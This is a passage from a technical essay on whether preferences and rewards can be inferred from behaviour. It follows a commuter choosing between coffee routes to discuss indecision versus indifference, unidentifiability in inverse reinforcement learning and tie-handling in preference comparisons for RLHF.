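These choices violate a standard assumption, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, a person who rejects $A'$ from a menu where they would accept B should not accept $A'$ from another menu that contains B. Given all three routes, the undecided commuter would accept A or B but not $A'$, because A is plainly better than $A'$. Given only $A'$ and B, they would accept $A'$. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one, under which a person may reject an option only if one of the options they accept beats it in every menu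 that contains both. The commuter's choices satisfy this weaker axiom because A beats $A'$ in every such menu.

An observer sees only one choice at a time, even from someone who would accept either route. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends the method to people whose choices vary. An observer can tell indifference from indecision by comparing how often the commuter takes $A'$ over A with how often the commuter takes it over B. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ who values A and B equally takes $A'$ over A on 27 per cent of mornings, and over B equally often. An undecided commuter never takes $A'$ over A but often takes it over B.

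Supporters of complete rankings can reply that routes A and $A'$ are easy to compare because they differ only in length, so an indifferent commuter might make fewer slips choosing between them than between B and $A'$. That would produce the same difference in frequencies without any incompleteness. Researchers have therefore also given people something to do besides choosing.

### Paying to wait and paying for a coin

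Letting people postpone a choice can help distinguish indecision from indifference. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, describes a two-session experiment run with Anthony Ziegelmeyer. In the first session, people could commit to a sure gain or to a lottery with two equally likely gains, or postpone the choice until the second. Committing at once earned a small extra sum, which an indifferent person should take, since either option will do. Enough people gave up the extra sum that the measure of indecision was significantly different from zero and stable across lotteries of different riskiness. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete.

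Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. Suppose quiet is worth 3 to the commuter on mornings with a headache and $-3$ on other mornings, and both are equally likely. The night before, the routes are exactly tied at $d = 0$, each worth 10 on average. By waiting until morning, the commuter can take B with a headache (13) and A without one (10), for an average of 11.5. They would therefore pay up to 1.5 to postpone the choice, even though their ranking is complete and the options are tied.

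Deferral is still useful evidence, but demonstrations don't show it. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. For most of the people whose behaviour was not fully rational by the usual standard, a model with incomplete preferences explained it better than rational choice did. In that model, a person chooses when one option is best and defers otherwise. The commuter cannot defer, because they have to get to work, and an observer will record whichever route they take. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment designed to tell indifference from indecision. It offered 282 people 50 menus of gift cards. They could select more than one card, which an indifferent person might do, or pay a small cost to defer, which makes sense for an undecided one.

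Other people vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked about 80 people to choose between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected question. In one part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning, and 90 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. In another part, each question came up three times in a row, which participants knew would happen, and 71 per cent still varied their answers at least once. A change of taste or a slip of memory is unlikely to explain different answers given within a minute or so. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. For some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 per cent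 did so at least once.

Paying for the coin flip never maximizes expected reward. A coin that picks A or B with equal probability is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one, and the fee makes it worse. If the options tie, the coin is worth the same as either, so even an indifferent person should refuse to pay. Agranov and Ortoleva paid participants for only one question, so the participants weren't seeking variety either. The commuter might be alternating between the shops because they are tired of yesterday's. In that case, the state has to include yesterday's shop, and each day's choice could be a strict preference.

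The results also contradict the Boltzmann model, in which people vary their answers most when the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people varied their answers almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, but these were not always the questions with the closest values. Differences in expected utility did little to predict when answers varied. An observer who treats a 50–50 split as a sign of equal value may therefore be mistaking a hard comparison for a tie.

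*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) gives stronger evidence, from an experiment that kept one option fixed, varied the other, and let people randomise between them at each step. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview of this research, reports that people choosing between a sure amount and a lottery with equal chances of \$20 or nothing wanted, on average, to randomise for every sure amount between \$5.30 and \$12. A person who prefers more money can be indifferent at only one of those amounts, so indifference can't explain the rest of the range.

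### Choosing "indifferent" again and again

Cettolin and Riedl looked for incomplete preferences with two urns of 100 red and black balls. One had a known mixture, which changed in steps of five balls over 21 questions, and the other had an unknown mixture that stayed the same. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was their colour. For each question, they could pick an urn or click "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked for them.

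Someone who is indifferent between the unknown urn and a 40 per cent chance should choose the known urn when it offers a 45 per cent chance and the unknown urn when the known one offers 35 per cent. They should therefore click the indifference button at most once. Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of their 55 participants, dropping those who made plainly inferior choices in the first or last question, though they report similar results for everyone. Of the 35, 48 per cent clicked the button at least twice, so they cannot have been indifferent every time they said they were.

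Carelessness is a poor explanation for the repeated clicks. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50 for another 50 people, 90 per cent of those they analysed clicked the button at most once. In a third experiment with 53 people, they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. About 60 per cent clicked at least twice, and the clicks moved to choices where the known chance of winning was higher, as we would expect if people have a range of beliefs about the unknown urn instead of a single estimate.

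A wish to randomise could still produce the same clicks. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Of the participants who showed the pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both descriptions. About half of all participants showed the pattern, so incompleteness is the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) also attributes deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

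It is unclear how far these findings apply to coffee. Nearly all of them come from lotteries and urns, where people have a reason to hedge because the outcome is uncertain. They don't have that reason when choosing between two familiar shops. In their overview, Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment in which about a third of people randomised when another person's money was at stake, but only 6 per cent did when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. In another experiment, people chose an option labelled "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10 per cent of the time. If a commuter alternates between two shops, a tie or a liking for variety seems more likely than a true inability to compare them, but alternation alone does not establish either.

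### Did the commuter notice the minute?

An exact maximiser who takes B at $d = 1$ either thinks quiet is worth at least a minute or ignores the minute. On the tie-breaker account, only the commuter who ignores the minute has a preference, so the observer needs to know which kind of commuter this is.

The observer can find out by removing the reason for taking the longer walk. Suppose the loud shop turns off its music and the commuter knows it.

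| Commuter | Loud and quiet shop | Both shops quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the minute, $w = 3$ | B (12 against 10) | A (13 against 12) |
| Likes quiet but leaves out the minute | B | no reason to favour either |
| Turns left out of habit | B | B |

A commuter who switches to A and keeps taking it has noticed the extra minute on B and had been accepting it for the sake of quiet. One who ignores that minute may take either route, so a single morning on A is weak evidence that a commuter cares about it. A commuter who takes B every morning may do so out of habit, or may like something else about the route, such as the post box. The observer can distinguish these two explanations by moving the post box or the front door, where the habit starts.

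The test does not separate a commuter who has overlooked the minute from one who knows about it and does not care. To tell them apart, the observer has to mention the minute. If both shops are quiet, a commuter who had overlooked the minute and minds it will now take A, while one who doesn't care still has no reason to.

When choices are noisy, the test takes many observations. At $\beta = 1$, a commuter who counts the minute takes A on 73 per cent of mornings when both shops are quiet, and one who ignores it takes A on 50 per cent. If the commuter does count the minute, an observer starting from even odds would need about 27 such mornings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they do.

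### False beliefs that look like tastes

The commuter must know that the music has stopped. A commuter who never walks past shop A will keep taking B because they still believe that A is loud.

Beliefs about the walk can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose a commuter does not value quiet but believes that route A takes 12 minutes. At $d = 1$ they expect a return of 8 from A and 9 from B, so they take B. An observer who sees on the map that A takes 10 minutes, and assumes the commuter believes this too, will infer $w \geq 1$. Seeing the commuter take B on more mornings would only make the observer more confident in this false conclusion.

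Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs of this kind affect the feedback that machines learn rewards from. In a randomised controlled trial, they gave 211 people an understanding of how a grid world worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. The participants gave feedback on navigation in the grid by comparing pairs of trajectories, correcting a trajectory, and switching the agent off. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause, indicated that their beliefs about the grid influenced all three forms of feedback. The effect also held when the grid looked different.

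Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation between people's beliefs and their feedback. The participants judged an agent rather than demonstrating the task, but people also plan their own routes based on what they believe, so the same problem should arise in demonstrations. Asking for comparisons or corrections instead of demonstrations does not avoid the problem. The observer has to check what the person believes, or correct any mistaken belief and watch again.

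### One behaviour, many pairs of reward and planner

Every test so far depends on an assumption about how the commuter's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can replace such assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

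$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward $R$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ when paired with a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. For the commuter who always takes B, this planner is "turn left at the door", and it fits the commuter's choices equally well with $w = 3$, $w = 0$ or $w = -3$.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such degenerate pairs. The first combines the turn-left planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third combines a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward with a reward of $-1$ for those same actions. More generally, if $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the opposite and always pursues it badly.

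Watching the same person in different environments reduces the ambiguities of the previous section. It does not necessarily reduce this one, because the mirror image makes the same choice as the original in every environment. A machine that picks the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

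Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Given the program for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits, a short addition can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. In any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of the reward and the planner takes equally little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

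They also argue that the pair most people would consider correct is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, and "reasonable language" is not precise. But even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to choose between a reward and its mirror image.

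### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about what someone else wants. To agree, people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

In the commuter example, the known weight on a minute of walking is one of these. A commuter who dislikes quiet, with $w = -3$, and always picks the worse route takes B at $d = 0$, as a maximiser with $w = 3$ does. At $d = 1$ with both shops quiet, A is worth 7 to this commuter and B is worth 6, so they take B, whereas the maximiser takes A. The observer can now tell them apart, but only by assuming that the commuter dislikes walking. If the commuter instead wants long walks and no coffee, and still always picks the worse route, their choices again match the maximiser's.

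Assuming that people are roughly rational excludes such a commuter, and few would object. The assumption helps much less with a commuter who has $w = 0$ and a habit of turning left, because following a habit when the options are tied loses no reward and is perfectly rational. The assumption also doesn't show which errors people make, so some researchers build known biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that any list of biases may omit an important one. They favour models in which people make good use of limited time and attention, which would explain many biases at once. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version in which apparent errors were efficient in the environment where people evolved, but they reject its assumption that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

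Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks with a known reward. An observer could pay the commuter to find the fastest way through several unfamiliar towns, record the errors, and then assume the commuter makes the same errors on the way to work. This lets the observer tell a reward from its opposite, but only if the commuter wants the money and plans the paid routes the same way as a sleepy walk to work. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers who learned the planner and the reward in two steps concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

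Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour, such as the commuter saying that they like quiet, might also help. Speaking is itself behaviour, though, and a commuter who dislikes quiet and always says the opposite of what they want would say the same thing. To learn from such statements, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of questions.

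Response times and brain activity are better candidates for new evidence, because the theorem treats a planner only as a link between rewards and policies and ignores how the person carries it out. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people thought for a long time about the first of three identical questions and hardly at all about the next two, which suggests that they were carrying out a plan. A commuter who slows down at the door on days when the map changes is probably not using the turn-left planner. But a measurement of brain activity doesn't by itself show whether a high number means "good" or "bad". Linking it to reward again requires an assumption, though experiments on pleasure and pain could make that assumption very plausible.

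Armstrong and Mindermann are therefore right that rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, but their argument does not make all assumptions equally doubtful. Everything else we know about people strongly supports the assumptions that they usually pursue what they want and usually say what they mean. Assumptions about how people behave when their options are tied have much weaker support.

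### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate expect that no behavioural model will ever be completely accurate. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. The amount of error an observer can tolerate depends on what they want to learn.

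For a single choice between two options, the Boltzmann model gets the ranking right whenever the person takes the better option more than half the time. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ changes the estimated size of $w$ but not its sign.

There is much less room for error close to a tie. With $w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the commuter would take B on 52.5 per cent of mornings. If a slight habit of turning right lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the observer infers $w = -0.02$ and concludes that the commuter prefers noise. When choices are very consistent, the strength of the preference is hard to estimate. At $\beta = 1$, a frequency of 99 per cent implies $w = 4.6$ and one of 99.9 per cent implies $w = 6.9$, so an error of less than one percentage point in the frequency changes the estimate by more than two minutes.

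Earlier experiments that Skalse and Abate review also found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the learned reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve. Mistakes about which options the person was considering can be catastrophic. If the commuter does not know that route A exists, taking route B reveals nothing about whether they value quiet, however good the model of their choices is.

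### Facts behind choices, or summaries of them

Some economists would say it is misguided to look for a preference behind the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states. On this view, "the commuter prefers quiet" summarises what the commuter chooses in various situations, and can be used to predict what they will do next. A taste and a habit then differ only as patterns of choice, such as whether the commuter goes to A or stays with B when the shops swap places.

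But the summary view has trouble with error. It would count a commuter who takes B because of a wrong map as preferring B, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean wanting to fail. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which ticket wins a lottery. Most economists have not followed Samuelson. According to the encyclopedia, the dominant view in economics and psychology is now that preferences are mental evaluations, although philosophers still dispute what economists mean by the term. If preferences are mental evaluations, it makes sense to ask whether a choice expressed one, and an observer can be wrong in a way that no further choice would reveal.

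Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, rather than having them as basic facts of this kind. They also argue that some values have no common unit. The commuter may have to work out on the spot whether quiet is worth a minute, and different reasons may come to mind on different days. Modeling the commuter with a single reward function assumes that the answer already exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives that can leave some options unranked, including utilities that are intervals instead of numbers.

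Suppose quiet is worth between 0.5 and 3 minutes to the commuter, with no more exact value. They prefer B when the detour is shorter than half a minute and A when it is longer than three minutes. In between, they have no ranking. Even perfect evidence would leave this interval, because the commuter's own valuation is an interval. An ambiguity set looks similar, but better evidence can shrink it to a point.

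Defenders of complete rankings can answer that the commuter takes some route at every $d$, so their behaviour fills the gaps anyway, and that one number is easier to estimate than two. This approximation is reasonable if the person's choices in the gap are stable, but poor if they depend on the weather or the wording of the question, because the algorithm will then output an exact value that the commuter does not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Such tasks probably include trading a minute's walk for a quieter coffee, but not choosing between a career and a family.

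## Collecting evidence that settles a tie

When $d = 0$, the commuter gives up nothing for quiet, so observing even a thousand mornings reveals little about how much they value it. An observer who can lengthen the quiet route can test whether the commuter will accept a longer trip for quiet, and one who can talk to the commuter can ask how much quiet matters to them.

### What further experiments can settle

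Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. With experimental unidentifiability, two rewards fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so watching the person there can rule one out. With representational unidentifiability, the rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can separate them.

They prove that, for an exact maximiser whose reward depends only on the state, two rewards are equivalent in this second sense only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This excludes potential shaping, because the reward it adds depends on the move from one state to the next.

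A constant reward fits any behaviour, so someone who is totally indifferent can behave exactly like someone with preferences. An algorithm that always recognised the indifference would misjudge the person with preferences. Amin and Singh therefore accept any answer when the true reward is constant.

An observer who can set the transition probabilities at will can settle everything else quickly. The observer first finds the best and worst states by letting the person choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. For each remaining state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, like the gamble in the pastry shop. The observer adjusts the gamble's probability until the person is close to indifferent. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(n/\epsilon)$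 for $n$ states and an error of $\epsilon$.

Nobody can rearrange a city like this, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer with a limited choice of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest part of the ambiguity set, watches the person there, and repeats. They tested it on simulated agents in $10 \times 10$ mazes whose walls the observer could move. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some cell by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. But the agents never made mistakes, and the observer saw what they would do in every cell of every maze, which is far more than anyone learns from watching a commuter.

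### Two environments or two discount factors

Noisy choices can reveal more. The formula that Cao and colleagues derive for maximal causal entropy leaves one unknown value $v(s)$ for each state. If the observer sees the same reward at work in a second environment, there is a second formula with its own unknowns $\tilde v(s)$. Both must give the same reward, so

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \Big[\tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s')\Big] - \Big[v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big],$$

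where the tildes mark the second environment. This gives one equation for every state and action, but only two unknowns for every state.

The equations settle the reward up to a constant if the two environments are different enough. To state the condition exactly, suppose that two functions $g$ and $h$ satisfy

$$g(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s') = h(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$$

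for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when $g$ or $h$ is constant. Two identical environments fail the test, because any $g = h$ satisfies the equation.

Comparing commuters who differ in patience can reveal potential shaping in a learned reward. Suppose $d = 0$ and the commuter does not care about quiet. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a learned reward can include the shaping rewards from the earlier example, 4.5 for heading to the quiet shop and $-5$ on leaving it, because they cancel out. For a more patient commuter with $\gamma = 0.99$, they add up to $4.5 - 0.99 \times 5 = -0.45$. If the learned reward were correct, this commuter would take route B on only 39 per cent of mornings at $\beta = 1$, so an even split shows that it is wrong.

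The two discount factors have to differ substantially. An observer needs about 80 mornings to tell 39 per cent from an even split at two standard errors. With $\gamma = 0.91$ instead of 0.99, the prediction is 48.8 per cent and the observer needs about 6,400 mornings. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the equations can magnify small errors in the estimated action probabilities.

Even two very different discount factors do not fully identify the reward in the commuter's three-state problem. Every path alternates between the front door and a shop, so no choice shows how the reward at the door compares with the reward at a shop. The choices do show how the rewards at the two shops compare, which matters for $w$.

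One can instead change the transition probabilities. This works if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but if it can also depend on the next state, potential shaping remains undetectable as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

In practice, it is hard to find demonstrators who share the same reward but have different discount factors. The observer could compare a patient commuter with an impatient one, but they may also differ in how much they like quiet. If their rewards differ, the equations may have no solution, and the observer then knows that an assumption was wrong.

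### A known task plus a hidden taste

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a problem much closer to the commuter's. The person maximises the sum of two rewards,

$$Y = R + \theta,$$

where $R$ is the task reward, which the observer knows and which changes from task to task, and $\theta$ is a hidden reward that the person brings to every task. In their example, $R$ rewards a car for parking in a tight space, and $\theta$ includes the driver's wish not to box in the neighbours. For the commuter, $R$ covers coffee and minutes and $\theta$ contains $w$. This is the difference reading of a preference, with the taste inside the person's reward.

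Knowing $R$ fixes the scale of $\theta$. Doubling $\theta$ while $R$ stays the same changes what the person does, because they will give up twice as much task reward to satisfy their own preferences. Amin and colleagues prove that an observer who can choose any task can determine $\theta$ up to an added constant.

Their algorithm for an observer who chooses the tasks is a binary search. In every state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state where the total reward is zero. The observer sets the task reward $R(s)$ for staying. If the person stays, the hidden reward $\theta(s)$ is at least $-R(s)$, and if they leave, it is at most $-R(s)$. The next task sets $-R(s)$ to the midpoint of the remaining range. If every hidden reward lies between $-1$ and $1$, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

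Exact ties do no harm here. If the person is indifferent at the tested value, that value is the answer. Whichever option they choose, the value stays at the edge of the remaining range, and later tests narrow the range toward it.

The known task reward also lets us confirm that a commuter is indifferent between the shops. If a commuter takes A when B is six seconds longer and takes B when A is six seconds longer, $w$ must be between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

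### Varying the commuter's detour

The small-bonus test described earlier shows whether the commuter values quiet at all, and longer detours show how much. Suppose the commuter takes route B at $d = 1$ and route A at $d = 6$. If they maximise exactly and notice the extra minutes, these choices imply $w \geq 1$ and $w \leq 6$. The most useful next test is $d = 3.5$, because either choice halves the range. Three more such tests, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, reduce it to about 0.3 minutes. If the observer already thinks that $w$ is probably below 2, the next test should split the probability evenly instead of the range.

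If the commuter follows the tie-only reading, the observer instead learns from the same two choices that the longest detour the commuter disregards is between 1 and 6 minutes, but not how much the commuter values quiet. The observer can tell the two readings apart by making both shops quiet, as in the previous section.

Binary search is efficient because it never repeats a test, but this also means one mistaken choice can spoil the result. Suppose $w = 3$, but the commuter, half asleep, takes B at $d = 3.5$. The observer then searches only between 3.5 and 6, and the estimate settles at 3.5. The commuter takes A in every later test, which is a warning sign. Repeating the test at 3.5 would reveal the mistake but take another morning.

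For people whose choices are noisy, the observer needs frequencies instead. A second commuter takes B on 80 per cent of mornings at $d = 0$ and on 50 per cent at $d = 1$. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of taking B are $\beta(w - d)$, so

$$\beta w = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(w - 1) = \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0.$$

The second equation gives $w = 1$, and the first then gives $\beta = 1.386$. At $d = 0$ the observer could determine only the product $\beta w$. With one other detour, the observer can determine each value separately because the extra minute reduces the reward by a known amount.

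The split at $d = 1$ is informative because the routes have equal total reward there once the person's taste for quiet is included. The strength of that taste must therefore equal the task reward the person gives up by taking the quiet route. We couldn't measure it from a tie in task reward alone.

These numbers hold only if the observer knows the frequencies exactly. With 20 mornings at each distance, an approximate 95 per cent interval for $\beta$ runs from about 0 to 2.8, so the commuter might hardly be responding to the routes at all. With 100 mornings at each distance, $\beta$ lies between about 0.8 and 2.0, and $w$ between about 0.7 and 1.3. Collecting that much data takes most of a working year, and the commuter's tastes and habits have to stay the same throughout.

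### Features that always come together

If route B is quiet and has a post box, and route A is neither quiet nor has one, varying $d$ cannot separate the values of the two features. A total of 3 could come entirely from the quiet or entirely from the post box.

Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They describe each policy by how much of each feature it collects. If some weighted combination of the features is the same for every policy, no choice of task rewards can reveal the hidden reward in that direction. Here the combination is quiet minus post box, which is zero on both routes. Amin and colleagues also measure how much the policies vary in their least varied direction, and their bound on the error in the hidden reward is inversely proportional to this measure. When every policy collects two features in equal amounts, the measure is zero, so the bound is infinite.

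The observer can break the tie by seeing whether the commuter takes a route with only one of the features. If no such route exists, the observer can ask whether the commuter would still take B if the post box were on A. The best features to ask about are those that hardly vary across the demonstrations, or vary only together, and the observer can identify them before asking. Asking is easier than changing the routes, but the answer is about a choice the commuter has only imagined.

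### Learning from a robot's mistakes

An observer often has no control over the tasks, so Amin and colleagues consider a robot that has to act in whatever task comes next. The person reviews the robot's proposed behaviour and accepts it if its loss under the person's whole reward is at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.

The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the hidden rewards it still considers possible, and acts as if the centre $c$ were correct. Let $x$ describe how often the robot's policy visits each state, and let $x^*$ do the same for the person's. A mistake means that the person's policy is better by more than $\epsilon$ under the real reward. Under the robot's guess it is no better, or the robot would have chosen it:

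$$(R + \theta)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon, \qquad (R + c)\cdot(x^* - x) \leq 0.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon.$$

The real $\theta$ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the other half and encloses what remains in the smallest possible ellipsoid. With $n$ unknown rewards between $-1$ and 1, the total number of mistakes is at most

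$$2n(n+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{n}}{\epsilon},$$

however many tasks the robot faces and however awkward they are.

The commuter's robot has one unknown, $w$. If $w$ lies between $-10$ and 10 minutes and the commuter objects to losses above one minute, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ on the required scale and the bound is 14 mistakes. The real maximum is 4, because in one dimension each mistake halves the range. The bound grows quickly with the number of unknowns. In the five-by-five grid, which has 24 unknown rewards, the bound is about 6,300, because each mistake is guaranteed to remove only 2 per cent of the ellipsoid's volume. Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm's worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $n \log(1/\epsilon)$.

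A robot that makes few mistakes has not necessarily learned the reward. If every morning has $d = 0$, the robot can copy one demonstration and never err again, while $w$ remains unknown. Losses that are below $\epsilon$ or that the person fails to notice never prompt a demonstration, so this method leaves near-ties unsettled. Amin and colleagues say that a loss the person does not notice arguably should not count as a mistake. That is reasonable if the robot only has to fetch coffee, but less so if a psychologist wants to know whether the person likes quiet.

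The person also has to do more work than the basic bound implies. A single demonstrated path is a noisy sample of the best policy, so the robot has to average several before each cut. The number of mistakes can then grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, which is a factor of 100 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The person also has to start each demonstration from the state where the robot went wrong, because a fresh start might never lead there.

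### Asking, and allowing "about equal" as an answer

Instead of watching for weeks, the observer can describe two routes and ask the commuter which is better. If the commuter finds them equally good but has to pick one, the observer learns about the tie only by asking repeatedly. Allowing a third answer, "about equal", lets the commuter report the tie directly.

Two old statistical models extend the Boltzmann formula to this third answer. Give each option a strength, $x_A = e^{\beta V(A)}$ and $x_B = e^{\beta V(B)}$. In Davidson's model, from 1970, the probabilities are

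$$P(B) = \frac{x_B}{x_A + x_B + \nu\sqrt{x_A x_B}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{x_A x_B}}{x_A + x_B + \nu\sqrt{x_A x_B}},$$

with the same formula for $A$ as for $B$. The tie parameter $\nu$ sets how readily the person answers "about equal". With $\nu = 1$, equal options tie a third of the time. At strengths of 4 to 1, the stronger option wins with probability 4/7, the weaker with 1/7, and they tie with 2/7.

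Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, uses a threshold $\kappa \geq 1$:

$$P(B) = \frac{x_B}{x_B + \kappa x_A}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (\kappa^2 - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

It describes someone who senses the difference in value with some noise and answers "about equal" when the sensed difference is smaller than $\log \kappa$. This is close to Luce's threshold, except that the judgements vary from one occasion to the next. With $\kappa = 2$, equal options again tie a third of the time, but at strengths of 4 to 1 the probabilities are 2/3 for choosing the stronger option, 1/9 for choosing the weaker one and 2/9 for a tie.

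The second commuter's log-odds of 1.386 at $d = 0$ correspond to strengths of exactly 4 to 1. Suppose the commuter's answers are as noisy as their choices and the observer knows that $\beta = 1.386$. The correct value of quiet is then 1 minute, but the observer's estimate depends on how the observer handles ties.

| How the answers arise | Tie model fitted | Ties discarded | Ties counted as half a vote each |
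|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\kappa = 2$ | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Discarding ties does not distort the preference in Davidson's model, because the remaining answers still favour B by 4 to 1. In Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining answers favour B by 6 to 1, which overstates the preference. Splitting the ties between the options understates it in both models. Discarding ties also removes the most relevant evidence when the options really are equal. If a commuter answers "about equal" all twenty times, an observer who discards ties has no data left.

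In their experiments on learning rewards from comparisons, Knox and colleagues counted "same" as half a vote for each option and excluded "can't tell". This distinction is sensible because counting "can't tell" as a tie would treat indecision as indifference. But the half-votes pull the estimated values closer together, as in the last column of the table.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) select questions by how much the robot should learn from the answer, taking into account how hard the question is for the person. They also allow "about equal" as an answer. In simulations and a user study, their questions were easier and the robot learned faster.

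The commuter example shows why uncertainty about the answer is, on its own, a poor basis for choosing a question. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and $w$ is equally likely to be 0 or 3. If the observer asks which of two identical quiet shops the commuter would pick, the answer is completely uncertain but provides no information about $w$, and the commuter may find the question annoying. Asking about the original routes at $d = 0$ yields about 0.21 bits of information on average, where one bit would be enough to identify $w$. Asking at $d = 1.5$ yields about 0.31 bits, because a commuter with $w = 0$ probably says A and one with $w = 3$ probably says B. Whether even this question is worth interrupting the commuter depends on what the observer will do with the answer.

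### Comparing rewards, or comparing decisions

Asking people to compare segments of behaviour raises a further problem, because the observer has to assume what they base their preferences on. Most work on RLHF assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment and prefer the one with the larger sum. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where each segment starts and ends.

Suppose the commuter is 10 minutes from the office on route A and watches two clips, each two minutes long. One shows a walker heading towards the office, and the other shows the walker heading away from it. Each minute has a reward of $-1$, so the rewards in each clip sum to $-2$. The usual model therefore predicts a tie, but nearly everyone would prefer the first clip.

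Regret, the measure that Knox and colleagues propose, is the return a segment gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. When outcomes are certain, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$
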